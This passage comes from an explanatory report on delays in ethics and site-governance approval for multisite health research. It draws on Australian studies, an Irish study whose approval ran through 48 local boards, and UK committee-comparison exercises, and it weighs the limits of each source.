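The comparison has weaknesses. Crosby and colleagues excluded 95% of the eligible openings because the records were incomplete, and all the data came from one research company. The difference in ethics times was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for features such as the trial's phase and disease. The difference in opening times remained significant after adjustment, but not when they left out 19 sites whose opening dates they had estimated.

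Signatures and contracts seem to account for some of the remaining time. *Inconsistencies and time delays in site-specific research approvals hinder collaborative clinical research* covers Australian studies of cancer in adolescents and young adults. Governance applications needed original signatures from a median of 3.5 people outside the research team, which took a median of five weeks to collect. Governance approval took a median of six weeks, and each contract took 7.5 weeks. The researchers concluded that duplicated and inflexible governance work had cancelled out the benefits of central ethics review. The time spent collecting signatures before a site can apply would also help explain the 100-day gap in the national data.

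Staff at rural Australian health services gave a similar account in *The Australian clinical trial landscape*. They said ethics approval had improved in recent years, but most still described the combined approval process as long and inconsistent.

Changes to site procedures may shorten start-up times. The average start-up time fell from 526 days to 430 after a pilot of good practice, according to slides published by MTAA, the trade association for Australia's medical technology companies. The time between a site's authorisation and its opening fell from 45 days to 37. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes during the pilot could have contributed.

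### Ireland: 48 boards for one study

An Irish study of ageing among people with an intellectual disability shows the drawbacks of leaving approval with many local bodies. The study is not a drug trial, so the EU's system does not cover it. The researchers recruit through disability services, and each service or its regional health office decides whether to approve the study. McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) recount 15 years of applications in *IRB challenges in multisite studies*.

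Before the first wave of interviews, the researchers' university took two months to approve the study. The researchers then needed approval from 45 more boards, covering 138 service locations, and obtaining it took 18 months. For the second and third waves, most boards were willing to consider the university's new approval and a letter listing the changes instead of a full application. Even so, reaffirming approval for the third wave took six months.

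By the fourth wave, in 2019, there were 48 boards. Of these, 43 accepted the university's approval and a letter, in effect an informal version of mutual acceptance. Almost nine in ten boards approved the study within 13 weeks, but six took between 21 and 47 weeks. The researchers made 326 calls and emails to get the approvals, 70 of them to one organisation that wanted a full application, a data protection assessment and its own versions of the consent documents.

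The slow approvals delayed interviews at the services concerned by one to eight months. At one organisation, existing participants could take part in only some of the study, and the researchers could not recruit anyone new. A national average would not show that people whose experiences the study was meant to record missed some or all of it.

Some participants could not give explicit consent, and new data protection rules required the researchers to get special permission to include them. In Ireland, a national committee answered this difficult ethical question once for the whole study, while dozens of boards were still handling paperwork about a study they had already approved.

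### When several committees review the same application

The HRA runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debates, in which several UK ethics committees review the same application and compare their opinions. As with the SUPPORT consent forms, agreement between the committees would not show that they were right.

Barnett and colleagues' hand hygiene study amounted to an unplanned exercise of this kind. Committees classed it as high-risk in Queensland and low-risk elsewhere. Two hospitals regarded it as quality improvement and asked the researchers not to submit an ethics application. One committee wanted 30 printed copies of the paperwork, totalling more than 7,000 pages, although it knew that another had already approved the study. Local conditions could justify some differences, but they do not obviously explain why a survey of nurses about hand washing would be riskier in Queensland.

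Barnett and colleagues argue that committees have a strong incentive to reduce risk and little reason to save researchers money, because the committees don't bear the cost of delay. Barnett and colleagues suggest publishing review times for every committee and site, using the same definitions nationwide. This would expose slow reviewers but could also reward careless ones, unless somebody checked the quality of their decisions.

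In the fourth wave of the Irish study, none of the boards asked for a change to the protocol, and 47 of the 48 accepted the study documents as they were. The extra reviews therefore achieved very little that year. But most of the boards had known the study for about a decade, and a university committee had just approved it again, so there were probably few faults left to find. The first wave would have been a better test of what 45 local boards could add, but McCausland and colleagues report only how long those approvals took, not what the boards asked to change.
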